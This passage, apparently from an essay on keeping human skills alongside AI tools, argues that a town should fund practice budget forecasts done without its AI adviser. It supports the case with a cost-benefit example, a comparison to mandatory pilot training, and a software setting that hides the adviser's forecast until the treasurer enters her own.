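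The town has a better reason to pay for practice. Suppose two practice forecasts a year cost $2,000 in staff time, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that the adviser fails in a way that would cost the town $200,000 unless someone on its staff could take over. The practice would then be worth up to $4,000 a year, twice what it costs. An insurer that covered such losses could charge lower premiums to towns whose treasurers passed a test without the adviser's help.

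A council may still cut the practice in a tight year, because the saving is immediate and the failure may never happen. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by requiring every airline to train and test its pilots, so no airline can undercut its rivals by skipping the training. A state could similarly require each town, or each group of small towns, to keep someone who can produce a budget without AI.

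Developers could at least make such rules easy to follow, for example with a setting that hides the adviser's forecast until the treasurer has entered her own. The council should control that setting, because if it were left to treasurers, it would probably be turned on by those who already enjoyed working things out for themselves.
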